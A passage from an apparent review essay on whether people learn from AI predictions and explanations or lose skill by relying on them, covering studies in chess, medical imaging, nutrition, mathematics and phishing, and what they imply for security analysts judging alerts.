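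Experts can learn from a model too. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts and got better at solving such positions. This is good evidence of learning from a model because the concepts seem to go beyond what people already knew about chess. But four players are too few to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice. The researchers also selected the concepts and positions for teaching, which is very different from putting a list of SHAP values next to an alert.

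### Learning without an explanation

People can also learn from a model's predictions when nobody explains them. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, ran two experiments with 576 medical trainees learning to recognize lung cancer on CT scans. In the first, trainees attended a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. Some trainees also saw the AI's output for each case, which included an outline of the suspicious spot, an estimate of the probability of cancer, and seven measured features such as volume and location. The trainees then judged 30 new scans. Among those who did this without AI, trainees who had seen the AI's output in the workshop were right 71.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who had not.

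In the second experiment, He and colleagues removed the diagnostic features from the workshop and left only the outline and the probability. These trainees still did better than the control group on the last 15 scans, at 82.4% against 77.8%, which shows that people can learn without a list of reasons. He and colleagues describe this benefit as smaller than the one with all the features, but the gain in accuracy was larger, at 4.7 points against 3.2. The two gains come from different trainees and partly different scans, so they don't show that the features were harmful.

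An outline shows people where to look, so it is partly an explanation. It may have been enough because the trainees could compare the spot with the AI's estimate and work out what makes a spot suspicious. An analyst who sees only a score of 0.80 next to a login record with dozens of columns would find it harder to work out what makes a login suspicious.

### Better decisions without learning

In Gajos and Mamykina (2022), *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, people decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. For each fact, people answered one question at the start, one with help from a simulated AI, and one later without help. The kind of help was different in each of the three experiments.

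Improvement was measured as a share of the possible improvement. For example, going from 60% to 70% correct counts as 0.25, because the person gained 10 of the 40 available percentage points. If performance got worse, the drop was divided by the starting score instead.

| Help from the AI | Improvement with the help | Improvement later, without it | Later improvement after "correct" or "not quite" only |
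|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, shown after people had answered | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The last column is a baseline in which people had no AI and found out only whether their answer was right. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions at the time, but later did no better than this baseline. Gajos and Mamykina expected people to learn more if they had to answer first, but those people did not learn more. People did learn when the AI gave them the fact and left them to work out the answer, and a replication confirmed this. They learned about as much as people who received a correct answer followed by an explanation, who scored 0.32 in the same experiment.

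The simulated AI was always right, so these results don't show what happens when an explanation is misleading. The screen design may also have affected the results, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in the successful version and to the recommended answer in the others. People who enjoy hard thinking gained more from explanations without recommendations than people who enjoy it less (0.39 against 0.26).

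Gajos and Mamykina's explanations gave people a fact about food that they still had to apply to the meals. A SOC couldn't get the same effect by hiding the score and leaving the SHAP values on the screen, because an analyst who sees six red bars all pointing toward an attack can guess the verdict without thinking about the login.

### Doing worse after the AI is gone

AI help can also leave people worse off than if they had never had it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, either alone or with a chatbot that could give them the answer. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more questions.

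| Task | People analyzed | Correct: had AI / never had AI | Skipped: had AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 16-point gap in the first row is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants could pass this check with the chatbot's help, so more of them remained in the AI group. In the improved design, the researchers screened participants with a test before the chatbot appeared, and the gap shrank to 6 points. The difference in skipping was not significant in that experiment, but it was in the other two.

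In the improved fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. People chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start, though their scores before the experiment were similar.

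In two studies of logic puzzles, some people who had asked for help later performed worse than people who hadn't. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), people could ask an AI to reveal the positions of some of the six objects in each puzzle. The 24 heaviest users later placed 4.15 objects correctly without help, compared with 4.99 for people of similar initial ability who had not used AI, and took about 37 seconds longer per puzzle. Light users did no worse than similar people without AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for help later got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. In both studies, people who were struggling may simply have asked for more help. Wu and colleagues matched people on their earlier performance, which reduces this problem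 but can't remove it entirely.

There are also signs that people can lose skills they already have. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) reports signs of possible deskilling in people who marked faces in video with an AI's help and then went back to their usual manual tool. Trattner cites an observational study that found that doctors who perform colonoscopies lost skill after working with AI. Such a study can't rule out that other changes at the hospitals caused the loss, but it concerns experienced professionals, as a study of a SOC would.

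### Why the results differ

A simple explanation is that people learn when they have to think before they get the answer. This fits the experiments with fractions and with explanations that lacked a recommendation. It also fits a high-school experiment that Trattner cites, in which students who practiced with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later mathematics exam, while a version that gave hints largely prevented this. In two studies of games, with 139 and 111 people, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*) found that people did better alone afterwards if the assistant had explained the current state of the problem, and worse if it had told them what to do next. This is a correlation, so better players may have asked for different help.

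But in Gajos and Mamykina's study, people who answered before seeing the recommendation learned nothing extra. They had thought about the meals, but they could then accept or reject the recommendation without using the fact in the explanation. Learning seems to depend on whether people have to use the evidence or the explanation to reach an answer.

Trattner's theory states this idea precisely for practice in which people judge whether evidence supports a claim and get a correct explanation from another source after each answer. A task is *copyable* if a person can complete it by repeating the AI's verdict, as with "Is this login hostile?" A task is *check-requiring* if the person has to apply the relevant rule even when the verdict is right. For example, "Which of these facts would change the verdict: a flight booking, a longer password or a different browser?" requires the analyst to think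 about why the login is suspicious.

On copyable tasks, the theory assumes that people check less as they come to trust the AI. It gives their estimate of the AI's reliability as

(κρ + m) / (κ + n)

where ρ is the reliability they were told, κ is how many observed verdicts that statement is worth to them, and m is the number of correct verdicts among the n they have seen. Suppose an analyst hears that a detector is right 80% of the time and gives this as much weight as ten verdicts. After 20 correct verdicts in a row, the estimate is (8 + 20) / 30, or 93%, so the analyst has less reason to check the next alert.

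Each check adds one unit of strength to the analyst's memory of a rule, and reading an explanation without checking adds only a small fraction of a unit. If that fraction is 0.1 and the analyst checks 30 of 100 alerts, the checked alerts add 30 units and the other 70 add 7, for a total of 37, compared with 100 if every alert had required a check. People may therefore learn less from an AI that is always right than from one they know makes mistakes, which Trattner calls the *accuracy paradox*.

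Trattner has tested the theory only in simulations, which show what follows from its assumptions but not whether they are true. The theory does offer a plausible reason why the medical trainees learned even though the AI gave them complete answers. In the second experiment by He and colleagues, one group had the AI for the first 15 scans and then worked alone. They classified 87.7% of the remaining scans correctly, about 10 percentage points more than trainees who never had the AI. While they had the AI, they rejected 76% of its wrong classifications but only 14% of its right ones, so they must have been examining the scans themselves. They knew the AI could be wrong, the scan stayed on the screen, and the best performers won money. In the fractions experiments, by contrast, people could copy the answer and their pay didn't depend on being right.

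An analyst's work has some of both. The login record stays on the screen and mistakes matter, but the analyst can also close an alert by copying the verdict. The theory also assumes correct feedback after every case, which analysts often don't get.

### Retained skill in security

The PhishXplain experiment described earlier is the best evidence in security that people learn from explanations, because participants still benefited when no warning was on the screen. But it mainly concerns beginners, not professional analysts.

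Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, also report a learning effect. They had 34 people judge six emails, three alone and three with a language model that pointed out suspicious details. About half had the model's help first, and their accuracy continued to improve when they then worked alone. They suggest that language models could help train people. However, nobody judged all six emails alone, so the improvement may have come from practice. No group saw the model's verdicts without its reasons, either.

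In a second task, 24 people with some cybersecurity training but no experience of intrusion detection looked for attacks in network data. They all worked alone first and then with the model, so this part of the study can't show what they retained. About 40% said they had learned something new, but in the experiment with street pictures, such ratings were almost unrelated to performance.

Spotting a false news story is somewhat like spotting a phishing email, so research on misinformation gives a reason for caution. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged content better while they could talk to an AI, but they later detected less fake content on their own. Their judgment of real content stayed stable. If analysts in a SOC followed the same pattern, they would miss more attacks and raise as many false alarms as before. The study had no comparison group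 without AI, so the decline may have occurred because the later fake items were harder to spot.

None of the fraud or alert-triage experiments described earlier tested people after taking the tool away, so they don't show whether analysts learn from explanations or lose skill by relying on them. Analysts at Sandia weren't tested without the malware panel either, and they rarely opened it when they had it.

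A SOC could run the missing test with old alerts whose causes it already knows. For a few months, some analysts would work with scores alone and others with scores and explanations. Both groups would then judge the old alerts without scores or explanations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%, each group would need about 1,100 judgments. With ten analysts per group and five minutes per alert, that is about nine hours for each analyst, and more if some analysts are much better than others.

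Even if analysts do learn, what they learn can go out of date because attackers change their methods. Chess players don't have this problem, because the rules of chess stay the same. Suppose 90% of phishing emails contain spelling mistakes, but only 10% of genuine emails do. An email without mistakes is then good evidence that it is genuine. If attackers start using language models and only 10% of their emails contain mistakes, spelling no longer helps. An employee who still trusts well-written emails will miss most attacks, and may do worse than someone who never learned to look for mistakes.

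If a SOC retrains its detector on recent attacks, new explanations could show analysts which signs have replaced the old ones. This works only if analysts keep reading the explanations and the detector relies on real signs of attack. For example, analysts who learned from a detector trained on CIC-IDS2017 might mistake its time-to-live shortcut for a real sign of attack.

General rules may stay useful longer than particular signs. Trattner cites studies in which school lessons or a podcast taught people rules for judging claims about medical treatments, and those people still benefited a year later. A comparable rule for an analyst might be to check whether an employee could have been where a login came from. An intruder can avoid appearing to log in from a suspicious country by connecting through a computer in the employee's home city, but an analyst using the rule would still catch the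 login if the employee was abroad that night.
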